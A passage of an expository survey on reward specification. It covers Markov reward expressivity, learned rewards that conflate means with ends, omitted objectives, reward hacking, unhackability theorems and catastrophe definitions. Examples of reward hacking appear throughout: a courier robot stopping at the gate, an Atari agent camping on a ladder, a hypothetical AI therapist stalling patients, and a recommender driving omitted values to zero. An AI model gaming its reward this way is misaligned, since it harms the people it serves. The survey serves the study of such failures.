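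Adding memory lets a reward express the original task. The designer gives 1 point at number 2 if the robot uses the same side as it did at number 1, and nothing otherwise, so LL and RR earn the point and the mixed policies do not. To keep the reward Markov, the designer adds the previous action to the state, which makes "at number 2 after going left" and "at number 2 after going right" different states. The proof no longer applies because the robot's action at number 1 now affects which state comes next.

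This works only if someone knows what the state has to record. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives two examples, keeping a promise and wanting one's life to have narrative coherence. A reward can't easily capture either unless the state already contains the relevant past.

Abel and colleagues found that rewards also fail to express preferences about situations that never arise. If the courier's route never passes number 3, two policies that differ only in what they do at number 3 have the same value, so no reward can separate them. Bowling and colleagues don't count this as a genuine preference, since the two policies produce identical histories. That seems reasonable when the designer knows for certain where the robot will go, but in practice someone may care a lot about what a robot would do in an emergency that never came up in training.

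### Finding a reward when one exists

Whether a suitable reward exists is something a program can check. Once a policy is fixed, so is the expected number of times it visits each state, with later visits discounted. Its value is those numbers multiplied by the rewards, so "this policy must beat that one" becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. For the courier, with d points for delivery, m off per minute and f off for the flowers, the owner's ranking requires

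d − 10m > 0 and d − 5m − f < 0.

The values 10, 0.5 and 12 are one solution among infinitely many.

Abel and colleagues give such a method for each of their three kinds of task. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the method only has to compare them with policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one action. It either returns a reward or reports that none exists, and its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. If the designer restricts the reward to a limited set of numbers, the problem becomes NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient way to solve every case.

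To see how common the failures are, they tested the method on small artificial worlds, typically with four states and three actions, drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward that fitted them. Sets of very dissimilar policies were harder to express than sets of similar ones. The failures therefore also occur outside contrived puzzles, though random sets of policies don't much resemble what a person would ask for.

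Another experiment used a reward designed for two very cautious policies in the grid world with the fire square, where the agent sometimes slips sideways. A standard learning algorithm soon found one of the two. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the algorithm came close to these policies but matched neither, because that reward favours slightly different behaviour.

Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several worlds but no single reward that suits them all. A designer who doesn't know which world the agent will face may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward.

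### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues asked what a person's preferences must be like for a Markov reward to be enough. Their answer adds one axiom to the original four, which they call *temporal γ-indifference*. Take any single step t and any two continuations A and B, and write t·A for the step followed by A. The axiom assigns each step a number γ(t) between 0 and 1. Writing γ for γ(t), it requires the person to be indifferent between two gambles:

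- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and B with probability γ/(1 + γ)
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and A with probability γ/(1 + γ)

The axiom takes this form because it can mention only preferences, not numbers. Translated into utilities, it becomes much shorter:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

Putting the same step before two continuations may shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it. If t is a minute's wait and γ(t) is 1, both gambles are fair coin tosses. One gives the owner either a wait followed by A, or B straight away. The other gives her either a wait followed by B, or A straight away. She has to be indifferent between the gambles, even if A is much better than B.

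The theorem says that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ(t) that represent it, with the utility of a history built up one step at a time:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The owner of the two houses breaks the fifth axiom because the earlier step reverses her preference between the two continuations. After a parcel on the left at number 1, she prefers left at number 2, and after a parcel on the right, she prefers right. She satisfies the first four axioms, and her wish about how the two actions go together isn't strange.

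The theorem is more general than the usual setup because it lets the discount differ from step to step. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that most reinforcement learning uses a constant discount. Skalse and Abate find axioms of this kind hard to use in practice, and prefer to ask directly which familiar kinds of task a Markov reward can express.

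### Several objectives, risk and possibility

If only the best policy mattered, rewards could express nearly every goal. For any policy that always does the same thing in the same state, a reward of 1 whenever the robot does what that policy would do, and 0 otherwise, gives that policy the highest possible value. Skalse and Abate set the harder test of reproducing the whole ranking of policies.

Their first result is that when a task has several objectives, each with its own reward, a single Markov reward can reproduce the combined ranking only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Apart from degenerate cases, this rules out giving one objective strict priority over another, maximising the worst-performing objective, counting how many objectives reach a threshold, and maximising one objective once another has reached a minimum.

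If "undamaged" takes strict priority over "delivered", the courier's options rank Careful, Stay, Fast, and a penalty of 12 gives the same ranking. Strict priority and the reward can disagree, however, when damage is uncertain. Suppose a robot plans to take the Careful route but has some small probability ε of going through the flowers instead. An owner who gives the flowers strict priority prefers Stay to this robot however small ε is. Under the reward, the robot's value is 5 − 9.5ε, which is higher than Stay's until ε reaches about 0.53. Raising the penalty to 12,000 lowers this threshold to about one in 2,400, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

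Probably nobody feels this way about a flower bed. Most people would accept a one-in-a-million risk to their flowers to get a parcel, so a large finite penalty describes their preferences better than a strict priority does.

A hard limit on risk causes a different problem. Suppose the owner allows at most a 50% chance of damage and, within that limit, wants the parcel as quickly as possible. She prefers Careful to Fast, since Fast is certain to ruin the flowers. Mixing Careful equally with itself just gives Careful. Mixing Fast equally with Careful gives a coin toss between the two, which stays within the limit and takes 7.5 minutes on average instead of 10. She therefore prefers the coin toss to Careful, even though she prefers Careful to Fast, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar case, and another in which a limit violates continuity.

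Risk aversion creates difficulties even when people's preferences satisfy the first four axioms. Skalse and Abate observe that most people would take a certain $900,000 over a 50% chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble is worth $1,000,000 on average. Economists represent this preference with a concave utility function, which rises more and more slowly as the money increases. A designer might hope to apply such a function to a robot's return by adjusting its rewards.

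Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible in general. If γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards put all conceivable runs in the same order, then one return is a positive affine transformation of the other. The designer therefore can't keep that order while making the new return a nonlinear function of the original. Whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much one already has, and a Markov reward doesn't record that.

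The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that are impossible in a particular world. In a world that branches like a tree and never revisits a state, a designer can shape the return freely. Skalse and Abate don't think this helps much, because the designer would need to know the world in detail and the reward might produce different behaviour in other worlds. A more general remedy, as with the two houses, is to make the points earned so far part of the state.

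The third class consists of *modal* tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. One example is "Always be able to return to the start", which an agent can obey without ever going back. For any one world, the designer can write an ordinary reward that gives the same ranking by finding and penalising every state from which return is impossible. But no single reward works in every world unless the modal part makes no real difference to the ranking.

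Skalse and Abate think such tasks matter for safety. A robot trained in a simulation to avoid unsafe states may still enter them if the simulation is slightly wrong, whereas a robot trained to avoid places from which it could quickly become unsafe has a margin for error. They also regard avoiding side effects as naturally modal. Klassen and colleagues' approach fits that description well, since it is based on how a plan affects other agents' ability to act.

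Machines can still learn tasks of these kinds. Specialised algorithms already exist for strict priorities, limits, risk and some modal tasks.

### Temporal logic, reward machines and other languages

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective. For all 289 ordered pairs, they established whether the first specification method can produce every ranking of policies that the second can. They considered only policies that choose actions based only on the current state.

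A *reward machine* formalizes a reward with limited memory. It has a finite number of internal states, moves between them in response to events, and gives a reward that depends on the move. For the two houses, three states are enough: nothing delivered yet, last parcel delivered on the left, and last parcel delivered on the right. Reward machines can express everything Markov rewards can, and more.

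Temporal logic can express some preferences that discounted rewards cannot. A formula such as "the robot never damages the flower bed" is either true or false of a run, and one can rank policies by the probability that it is true. For a robot that works forever and has no chance of damaging the flowers, that probability is 1. If the robot instead has a one-in-a-million chance of damaging them each day, it will almost certainly do so eventually, so the probability drops to 0. A discounted reward hardly changes, because most of the damage lies in the distant future. Subramani and colleagues show that under Markov rewards and reward machines, a tiny change in a policy can only cause a tiny change in its value, so neither can express a preference with this kind of sudden jump.

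But a temporal logic formula is still a single condition. In a world without chance, a policy that always acts the same way in the same state either satisfies the formula or doesn't. The formula therefore sorts such policies into at most two classes and can't put three of them in strict order.

A policy's long-run average reward is unaffected by anything that happens only near the beginning, so a single delivery counts for nothing in a run that never ends. Another language applies a function to a policy's expected return. It can express a goal such as succeeding at least half the time, with no preference for succeeding more often than that. A utility function over individual runs can't express this goal, because assigning success a higher utility than failure also makes a higher chance of success better than a lower one.

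The most expressive languages in the comparison include a bare ranking of all policies. Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise objectives written in these languages in general. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that a list of comparisons between whole histories would be enormous and give almost no guidance in a new situation. Rewards are useful partly because a few numbers determine a vast number of comparisons, and languages that avoid the limits of rewards tend to be less compact.

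### Values that people cannot compare

So far the owner has always known what she wants, as the completeness axiom requires. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that some choices involve values so different that it makes no sense to say which option is better. In its example, a person can stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Bowling and colleagues also acknowledge the difficulty, citing the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of whether virtues such as justice and mercy can be compared.

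Having no preference in this sense differs from being indifferent. Suppose the second country becomes slightly richer. If the person had been indifferent, she would now prefer the second country. If she still can't say which is better, she has what *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls a *preferential gap*. A utility function can't represent a gap because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The paper cites experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have incomplete preferences.

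One reply from defenders of completeness is that the person might reach a ranking if she had more information and more time to think. That is surely true of some gaps in people's rankings, but a person could know a great deal about both countries and still be torn.

She does have to live somewhere, so her choice will reveal a preference. But she might choose the first country because an application deadline is close, and choose the other if she faced the decision again. A utility function that treats her choice as a preference represents that preference as permanent.

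A more technical reply is that incomplete preferences leave an agent open to exploitation. An agent with no preference between x and y might swap x for y, and then swap y for a slightly worse version of x, ending up with something it considers worse than what it had. An agent can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* agrees with recent work arguing that rational agents need not obey expected utility theory. The refusal rule seems a sufficient answer to the exploitation argument, but it requires the agent to remember what it gave up, so its choices depend on its history.

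A related worry is that psychologists have found human behaviour to be systematically irrational. Bowling and colleagues reply that their theorem concerns only a person's goal, not how they pursue it. Someone can pursue a coherent goal badly. This reply accounts for mistakes in behaviour, but it doesn't deal with gaps in what the person wants.

Some formal languages can leave two options unranked. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests giving each option a range of numbers instead of a single number, or a list with a separate number for each value. Suppose the list covers delivery and flowers, and one option ranks above another only when it is at least as good on both. Then Fast and Stay are unranked, as they were under Wellman and Doyle's separate goals. A system that can't rank two options could ask the person what to do.

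### When no reward fits

A gap in a person's preferences does not by itself make a reward misaligned. As long as her strict preferences never run in a circle, we can rank any finite set of plans in an order that respects all those preferences, and assign numbers to match. A system that ranks the two countries for her therefore doesn't contradict her preferences. It has made a decision that she hadn't made, which may matter a great deal but is a different fault from misalignment.

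The owner of the two houses has four strict preferences, since LL and RR are each better than LR and RL. Preferring LL to LR requires f₂(L) to be larger than f₂(R), and preferring RR to RL requires the opposite, so a Markov reward can satisfy at most one of the two. The other two preferences conflict over f₁ in the same way. Without the extra memory, every Markov reward for this task therefore contradicts or fails to state at least two of her four strict preferences. In general, if no reward of a given kind respects all of a person's strict preferences, any reward of that kind will get some comparisons wrong, though the designer can influence which ones.

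The theorems don't measure how much harm this does. The wrong comparisons may involve policies that no training process would produce. Skalse and Abate list as an open question whether one can bound the loss when a single reward replaces several objectives.

The problem remains if the program learns the reward from the owner's choices. Skalse and Abate note that most reward-learning algorithms fit a Markov reward to their data, so a program could be trained on thousands of her choices and still return a reward that gets half of her preferences wrong. If the program also models people's choices as having some random error, it will treat the comparisons it can't fit as her mistakes.

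## How a learned reward comes to hold the wrong preferences

Even when some reward would express a person's preferences exactly, a program that learns from her choices may settle on a different one. One reason is that people choose many things because of what they lead to. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine an AI assistant watching Alice pick vegetables over ice cream. Her choice doesn't show whether she enjoys vegetables or picked them for her health and would rather have had the ice cream. In the first case, the assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

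### Means taken for ends

A common way to learn a reward is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour and ask which they prefer. The program assumes that a clip's appeal is the sum of the rewards in it, and that a person picks clip h over clip h′ with probability

σ(appeal of h − appeal of h′), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Two equally appealing options each have a 50% chance of being chosen, while one that is much more appealing than the other is almost certain to be. The program then searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely.

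Marklund and colleagues suppose that people judge clips differently. They also count the value V of the state where the clip ends, meaning what they expect to gain from there on. Take two one-step clips that start in the same state s₀, one ending in s and the other in s′. The person compares r(s₀) + V(s) with r(s₀) + V(s′), so her choice depends on V(s) − V(s′). The program attributes that choice to r̂(s) − r̂(s′), where r̂ is the reward it is learning. To match how often she picks each clip, it has to set

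r̂(s) − r̂(s′) = V(s) − V(s′).

If enough such clips connect all the states, r̂ equals V plus a constant in every state. The proof assumes unlimited data, so collecting more of her choices would not help. With longer clips, r̂ is a blend of reward and value.

To measure the blend, Marklund and colleagues define a *degree of conflation* β, between 0 and 1. A learned reward r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, for some c > 0 and some k,

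c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV.

The constants c and k only rescale and shift the reward. With β = 1, the program has taken value for reward entirely.

The paper's main example has three states, which we can picture as stops on a courier robot's round. The robot waits at the depot, where a parcel arrives each minute with probability ε. When one arrives, the robot takes it to the gate, where it loses 1 point per minute. It can either stay at the gate or go on to the door, where it earns M points, and then return to the depot.

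Let M be 20 and ε be 1/15. A full round takes 17 minutes on average (15 at the depot, one at the gate and one at the door) and earns 19 points, or about 1.12 per minute. Waiting at the depot earns nothing. Staying at the gate forever earns −1 per minute, the worst possible result.

With the depot's value set at 0, the gate's value is about 16.8, because being at the gate saves the robot an average wait of 15 minutes, each worth 1.12 points. The door's value is about 18.9. The gate's value is so far above its reward of −1 that conflating the two even slightly raises its learned reward a lot. The table gives the average learned reward per minute.

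| β | Deliver | Wait at the depot | Stop at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 0.05 | 1.17 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 0.10 | 1.22 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.15 | 1.26 | 0 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 2.10 | 0 | 16.76 |

From about β = 0.126, the learned reward ranks stopping at the gate above delivering, so the best policy under it is to stop there with the parcel. By the strict condition, the reward is already misaligned from about β = 0.056, because from there it ranks stopping at the gate above waiting at the depot, even though delivering still comes first.

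With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/100, a β of about 0.011 is enough to make the gate the best policy. When ε is small and M is large, the tipping point for β is roughly ε + 1/M, so it can be as close to zero as one likes. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any fixed degree of conflation, the gate is the best policy when M is large enough and ε is small enough. Their proof uses M > 9/β², which would be 400 for β = 0.15, but in the table M = 20 is enough.

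They trace this sensitivity to two properties of the environment. The agent can't often revisit the state with the high reward, and it can stay indefinitely in a state with high value but a reward well below average. The first property matters a great deal, because if a parcel were always waiting at the depot (ε = 1), delivering would remain the best policy in this example even at β = 1.

Including value in a learned reward isn't always harmful. Potential-based shaping also adds points when the robot reaches the gate, but it subtracts them when the robot leaves. Marklund and colleagues cite a related 2024 finding by Knox and colleagues that the best policies stay the same if the reward equals an action's *advantage*, which is its value minus that of the best available action. In the example, staying at the gate has an advantage of about −2.1 and moving on has an advantage of 0, so the robot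 moves on. But Knox and colleagues found that agents trained on learned approximations of the advantage did poorly.

The best evidence for the mechanism outside the toy example comes from a 2018 study in which Ibarz and colleagues used learned rewards to train agents on Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder and get a key, and completing the level ends the game. The agent received the learned reward for being on the top rung, and it stayed there indefinitely.

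Marklund and colleagues think something similar could happen with an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for progressively longer. If the learned reward function rewards each short abstention, and patients leave once they are cured, the AI may get more reward by never moving past the first minute. They add that a company would notice and fix this particular problem, though another instrumental goal might then take its place.

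Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect the exact definition of conflation to be too restrictive for real settings. So the argument shows that slight conflation can be disastrous, but not how often it is.

### Something left out

A reward can also fail because it omits something the person cares about. If the courier's reward leaves out the 12-point penalty for damage, Fast scores 7.5, Careful 5 and Stay 0, so the owner's last choice ranks first.

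A program that learns the reward can even mistakenly learn to penalize deliveries. Suppose its data record only whether the parcel arrived and how long the robot was out, and the owner reports her ranking of the three plans. She ranks Careful above Fast, and the only difference between them in the data is that Careful takes longer. One reward that fits her ranking gives 1 point for every minute out and deducts 7.5 for a delivery. Careful then scores 2.5, Stay 0 and Fast −2.5, which matches her order.

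This reward is aligned with her over the three plans, but only because it penalizes parcels and rewards time spent outdoors. It is no longer aligned with her when we add Botch, the abandoned trip through the flower bed. Botch takes 7 minutes, so it scores 7 and comes first, although she ranks it last.

The loss that an omission can cause depends on how much is missing. A policy's true value is P + Q, where P is the part the reward covers and Q is the part it leaves out. The policy that maximises P has at least as much P as the truly best policy, so the loss can't exceed the difference in Q between the two. For the courier without its damage penalty, that limit is 12 points. The actual loss is 9.5 points, because the true value falls from 5 for Careful to −4.5 for Fast.

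*The Policy Cliff* (2025) splits the true reward in the same way and derives that a policy trained on an incomplete reward is strictly worse than the best one. This holds only if the missing part would change the best choice. With a damage penalty of 2, for example, Fast would truly be worth 5.5 and Careful 5, so a policy trained without the penalty would still choose Fast, the better option.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gave an early general account of when leaving things out of an AI's objective becomes harmful. In its model, the world has L attributes, and the person is always better off with more of any of them, but limited resources force trade-offs. The designer gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot maximizes it as far as it can.

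If this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little more, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes, and score higher.

They illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its four attributes are ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is their sum, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The proxy includes only ad revenue and quality of engagement.

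Suppose the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16, and that no attribute can fall below 0. As the program shifts resources, it may pass through 5 for each attribute, which gives the highest possible total, 20. It ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and 0 for the other two. Along this path, the proxy rises from 2 to 14.1, while utility rises from 16 to 20 and then falls to 14.1. Somebody who checked only the early results would conclude that the proxy worked.

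In this version, the loss stops when diversity and well-being reach zero. The main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives conditions under which utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name:

- A large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible to reach or worse than that level. Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact for every u.
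- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

The first condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. For example, each further increase in ad revenue matters less and takes more from everything else. The courier example doesn't meet the second condition, because once the flower bed is ruined, it can't be damaged further. The theorem also assumes that optimisation continues to the limit, so it doesn't cover a system that stops early.

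According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), Wang and Huang proved that an agent that optimises a finite list of measured qualities must under-invest in the qualities the list omits.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. This is difficult because the robot must protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. The second is to keep changing the proxy so that, at each stage, it mentions the attributes that bring the most utility for a given amount of resources. In the website example, those are revenue and engagement at the start, so the incomplete proxy is a good one until the four attributes reach the same level.

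The guarantee for the second remedy holds only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with their attempts to change the proxy.

### Rewards that reverse each other

Conflation and omission both leave the designer with a proxy whose ranking of policies differs from the true one. Skalse and colleagues asked when it is possible to rule out harmful differences in advance. In symbols, two rewards that give policies the values J₁ and J₂ are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains π and π′ with

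J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

An unhackable pair of rewards is uninteresting if one reward is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same value and so can't reverse the other's ranking of any two policies, or if the two rewards are *equivalent*, meaning they rank all policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues asked whether a designer could use a simpler reward that ignores a few distinctions. Their example of a cleaning robot shows that this can work. If cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room never reverses the true ranking. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, even though their true values are 2.5 and 3.

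This hope fails once policies can involve chance. A proxy that gives the courier robot 1 point for a delivery without damage reverses none of the owner's preferences over the three plans, like the condition it is based on. But suppose the robot picks its route at random, taking Careful with probability 0.1 and Fast with probability 0.9. The proxy gives this policy 0.1, more than the 0 it gives Stay, but the policy's true value is 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 4.5 = −3.55.

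Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), any two unhackable rewards are equivalent unless one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value. A policy's value is a linear function of its visit counts, the expected number of times it takes each action in each state. If the policy takes every action with nonzero probability, a designer can change the visit counts slightly in any direction the environment allows. When two nontrivial rewards are not equivalent, a small change in at least one of these directions raises the policy's value under one reward and lowers it under the other, so the rewards rank the old and new policies in opposite orders.

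Considering only good policies doesn't prevent the reversal, because good policies can still differ slightly from each other. Suppose one robot takes Careful 96% of the time and otherwise stays at home, while another takes Careful 97% of the time and otherwise takes Fast. The proxy scores them 0.96 and 0.97, but their true values are 4.80 and about 4.72. The proxy still ranks the worse policy higher, though the difference in true value is now less than a tenth of a point.

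This affects the strict condition used here, because a reward that matches every strict preference of the owner can't reverse any of them. If her preferences over all stochastic policies come from a non-trivial reward, a learned reward is therefore aligned with her only if it reproduces her whole ranking, ties included.

With a finite list of policies, there is usually a proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, yet reverses none of its preferences. Lowering the damage penalty in the courier's correct reward from 12 to 7.5, where Fast ties with Stay, produces such a proxy. It is still misaligned, since the owner strictly prefers Stay.

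Skalse and colleagues used stopping at the tie to prove that such a proxy always exists for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the proof also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always do, for example, and a reward can only keep their order, reverse it or tie them. The correction, which the paper calls minor, doesn't affect the result about stochastic policies.

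The same paper extends the theory to a planning program that can choose badly despite having the correct reward, because its model of the world is wrong. Suppose the courier's reward includes the 12-point penalty, but the robot's map puts the flower bed in the wrong place. The robot then calculates an expected 7.5 points for Fast, as it would if the penalty were missing. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two world models that each rank some policies above others must either give identical rankings or rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

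To separate large reversals from small ones, the paper counts a pair of policies only if each model favours a different one by more than ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model misplaces at most a share δ of the probability at any step, no such reversal can occur as long as

1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ).

The left side measures how far ahead the program effectively plans. With δ = 0.001 and ε = 1, the limit is about 32 steps. A discount of 0.9 gives 10 steps, which is within the limit, but a discount of 0.99 gives 100, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

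### How much harm a reversal does

A hackable reward may do no harm, partly because the definition used by Skalse and colleagues also counts complex policies that score badly on the proxy but would do very well on the true reward. An agent optimising the proxy is unlikely to find such a policy. For example, they note that a program learning to wash dishes shouldn't be expected to solve climate change. They suggest weighting reversals, where the proxy and the true reward rank two policies in opposite orders, by how likely training is to encounter them, or ignoring reversals below some size.

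*Correlated Proxies* calls unhackability too restrictive. Its own definition requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward, which excludes proxies that were never reasonable. Under this definition, hacking has occurred when true reward falls below the base policy's level.

An error in a reward can even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy gradient training, which adjusts a policy in small steps towards outputs that score better. Under the true reward, the policy can put so much probability on a mediocre output that progress towards the best one stalls for an arbitrarily long time. A proxy reward that wrongly scores the mediocre output as low as the worst one avoids this stall. The proxy is misaligned because it omits the true preference for mediocre outputs over bad ones, but for some starting policies, training on it reaches good results much sooner than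 training on the true reward.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a definition of when a bad result counts as a catastrophe. It compares an agent's performance with two reference points. The *baseline value* is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and anything below it is harmful. The *orthogonal value* is what they would get from events unrelated to their preferences, such as a world whose state is drawn at random. The closer an agent brings people to the orthogonal value, the more it has undone of what makes their present situation good. For the courier, Stay is the baseline at 0. Fast, at −4.5, is harmful, but a ruined flower bed leaves nearly everything else people value in place.

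*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), notes that most known cases of reward hacking are benign but argues that capable agents could do far worse. It models an agent that knows its environment, cares only about outcomes and finds the policy with the highest proxy score. In the model, nearly all conceivable outcomes are worth close to nothing to people, so the present state of the world is a rare good one. Under the paper's conditions, a fixed proxy leads to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

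A random policy is safe in this model because an untrained robot only falls over. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something useful. The result is strong, but it depends on a perfect optimiser pursuing an objective that never changes, and under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, people would keep changing the objective.

Other proposed remedies try to improve the reward itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* corrects a proxy with human feedback and proves that the repaired reward is not hackable relative to two policies, a trusted reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. This guarantees that fully optimising the repaired reward won't leave people worse off than the reference policy would have. The guarantee doesn't cover the policies that training passes through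 before it reaches the best one.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes an approach by Ramé and colleagues, who average the parameters of several learned reward models. This tends to reduce errors specific to one model, and the researchers reported less reward hacking on held-out tests. Averaging can't be expected to restore something that all the models leave out, such as the flower bed if it appears in no one's data.

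Skalse and colleagues consider learned rewards almost certainly hackable. They advise using them only to train a policy in a controlled setting, where people can test the policy before deploying it.

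## System-level descriptions: goals of a whole agent or group

A designer who can't find a suitable reward can still rank the policies directly. For the courier that serves two houses, no Markov reward puts LL and RR above LR and RL, but the designer can still state that LL and RR tie for first and LR and RL tie for last.

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) defines an *experience* as a sequence of observations and actions. Because chance affects what happens, a policy acting in a fixed environment produces a probability distribution over experiences. A goal is a preference relation ≽ over such distributions, and each policy is ranked by the distribution it produces. Maximising expected reward is one of many such goals.

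If ≽ is transitive and every distribution is at least as good as itself, indifference divides the distributions into non-overlapping classes of equally desirable distributions. Amir and colleagues call these classes *telic states*, after the Greek word for an end or purpose. In their example, you can walk to the park by any of six routes. If you care only about reaching the park, all six belong to one class. If you also want coffee on the way, they split into routes that pass your favourite café and routes that don't. The courier's owner likewise puts Careful, Stay and Fast in three different classes, but two careful routes that differ only in which pavement the robot uses belong to the same class.

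### What a ranking adds and what it costs

Ranking distributions lets a designer state preferences about chance itself. Suppose the owner has one spare concert ticket and two neighbours who want it. She would rather the robot tossed a coin than gave the ticket to either neighbour for certain. If a utility function covers only who gets the ticket, the value of the coin toss is the average of the values of the two outcomes, which can't be higher than both. Her preference violates the independence axiom, but a ranking of distributions can put the coin toss first. The designer could also keep the utility function by recording the toss in the history and rewarding the robot for it, much as adding memory solved the two-houses problem.

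This freedom makes the description much longer. A world with ten states and four actions has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, policies that always take the same action in a given state. Even an ideal sorting method may need more than 19 million pairwise comparisons to rank them, whereas 40 numbers are enough to specify a reward for every action in every state.

As a shortcut, Amir and colleagues suggest picking a set of desirable experiences, such as all the paths that lead out of a maze, and ranking distributions by how likely they are to produce an experience in the set. But this amounts to giving those experiences a utility of 1 and all others 0, so it loses the extra expressive power and can't, for example, rank the coin toss first.

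They add that a real agent can't detect tiny differences, so they let the agent treat two distributions as equivalent if their probabilities of success are within some ε of each other. Equivalence then no longer divides the distributions into separate classes. With ε = 0.05, success rates of 80% and 84% count as equivalent, and so do 84% and 88%, but 80% and 88% do not. The tolerance can also cause misalignment, because an owner may strictly prefer 84% to 80%.

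Learning is harder too, since a bare ranking gives the learner no score to climb. Amir and colleagues propose choosing a desirable class S and measuring the current policy's distance from it:

R = the smallest D(P‖P_π) for any P in S.

Here P_π is the distribution that the policy produces, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. By Sanov's theorem, the probability that N runs of the policy look like a member of S shrinks roughly as e^(−NR).

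Suppose a robot delivers 80% of the time when it takes a north route and 20% of the time when it takes a south route. It chooses each route half the time, so it delivers on half its runs. Let S contain every distribution with deliveries on 80% of runs. Then R is about 0.19, and the probability that a batch of runs reaches 80% by luck falls roughly tenfold for every 12 runs added to the batch.

The closest member of S succeeds on 80% of runs and otherwise changes as little as possible. As before, 80% of its successes and 20% of its failures come from the north route, so 68% of its runs go north (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A robot that took the north route on 68% of runs would still deliver on only about 61%, because the routes haven't become more reliable. It would then repeat the calculation, and its share of northern trips would keep rising. Amir and colleagues derive this kind of matching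 for a choice between two levers and note that people behave similarly in repeated choices.

If the robot never delivers, however, the distance is infinite and doesn't indicate how to improve. A reward given only on delivery has the same weakness.

Amir and colleagues predict, but haven't tested, that their approach will learn faster on tasks with long delays. In their example, an animal gets food only if it visits several places in order, with a time limit between visits. They argue that a Markov reward would generally need an exponentially large set of states, with a marker for every place already visited and a timer for every interval. But this depends on the task's rules. If a missed deadline sends the animal back to the start, one counter and one clock are enough, and a reward machine can provide both.

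They also ask whether an agent can use the goal it has. A goal is *telic-controllable* if the agent can reach every class in the goal through a finite number of policy changes, each below a fixed size. When a goal fails this test, their algorithm replaces it with one that splits the unreachable classes. This makes sense for someone choosing her own goals. In the opening of a chess game, "develop the pieces" is a more useful goal than "checkmate the king". Revising the goal is harder to justify for a machine that works for somebody else. Splitting one of the owner's classes only ranks things she is indifferent between, which the strict condition allows, but merging two classes would erase a strict preference.

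### Every behaviour fits some utility function

In the descriptions so far, a designer has written the ranking down. An observer can instead watch a whole system and ascribe to it the goal that best explains its behavior.

The difficulty is that any behavior fits some utility function. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, based an argument on this observation, and AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates it with a creature that just twitches. An observer can choose a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history that occurred and 0 to every other history. The creature has then achieved the highest possible utility, whatever it did.

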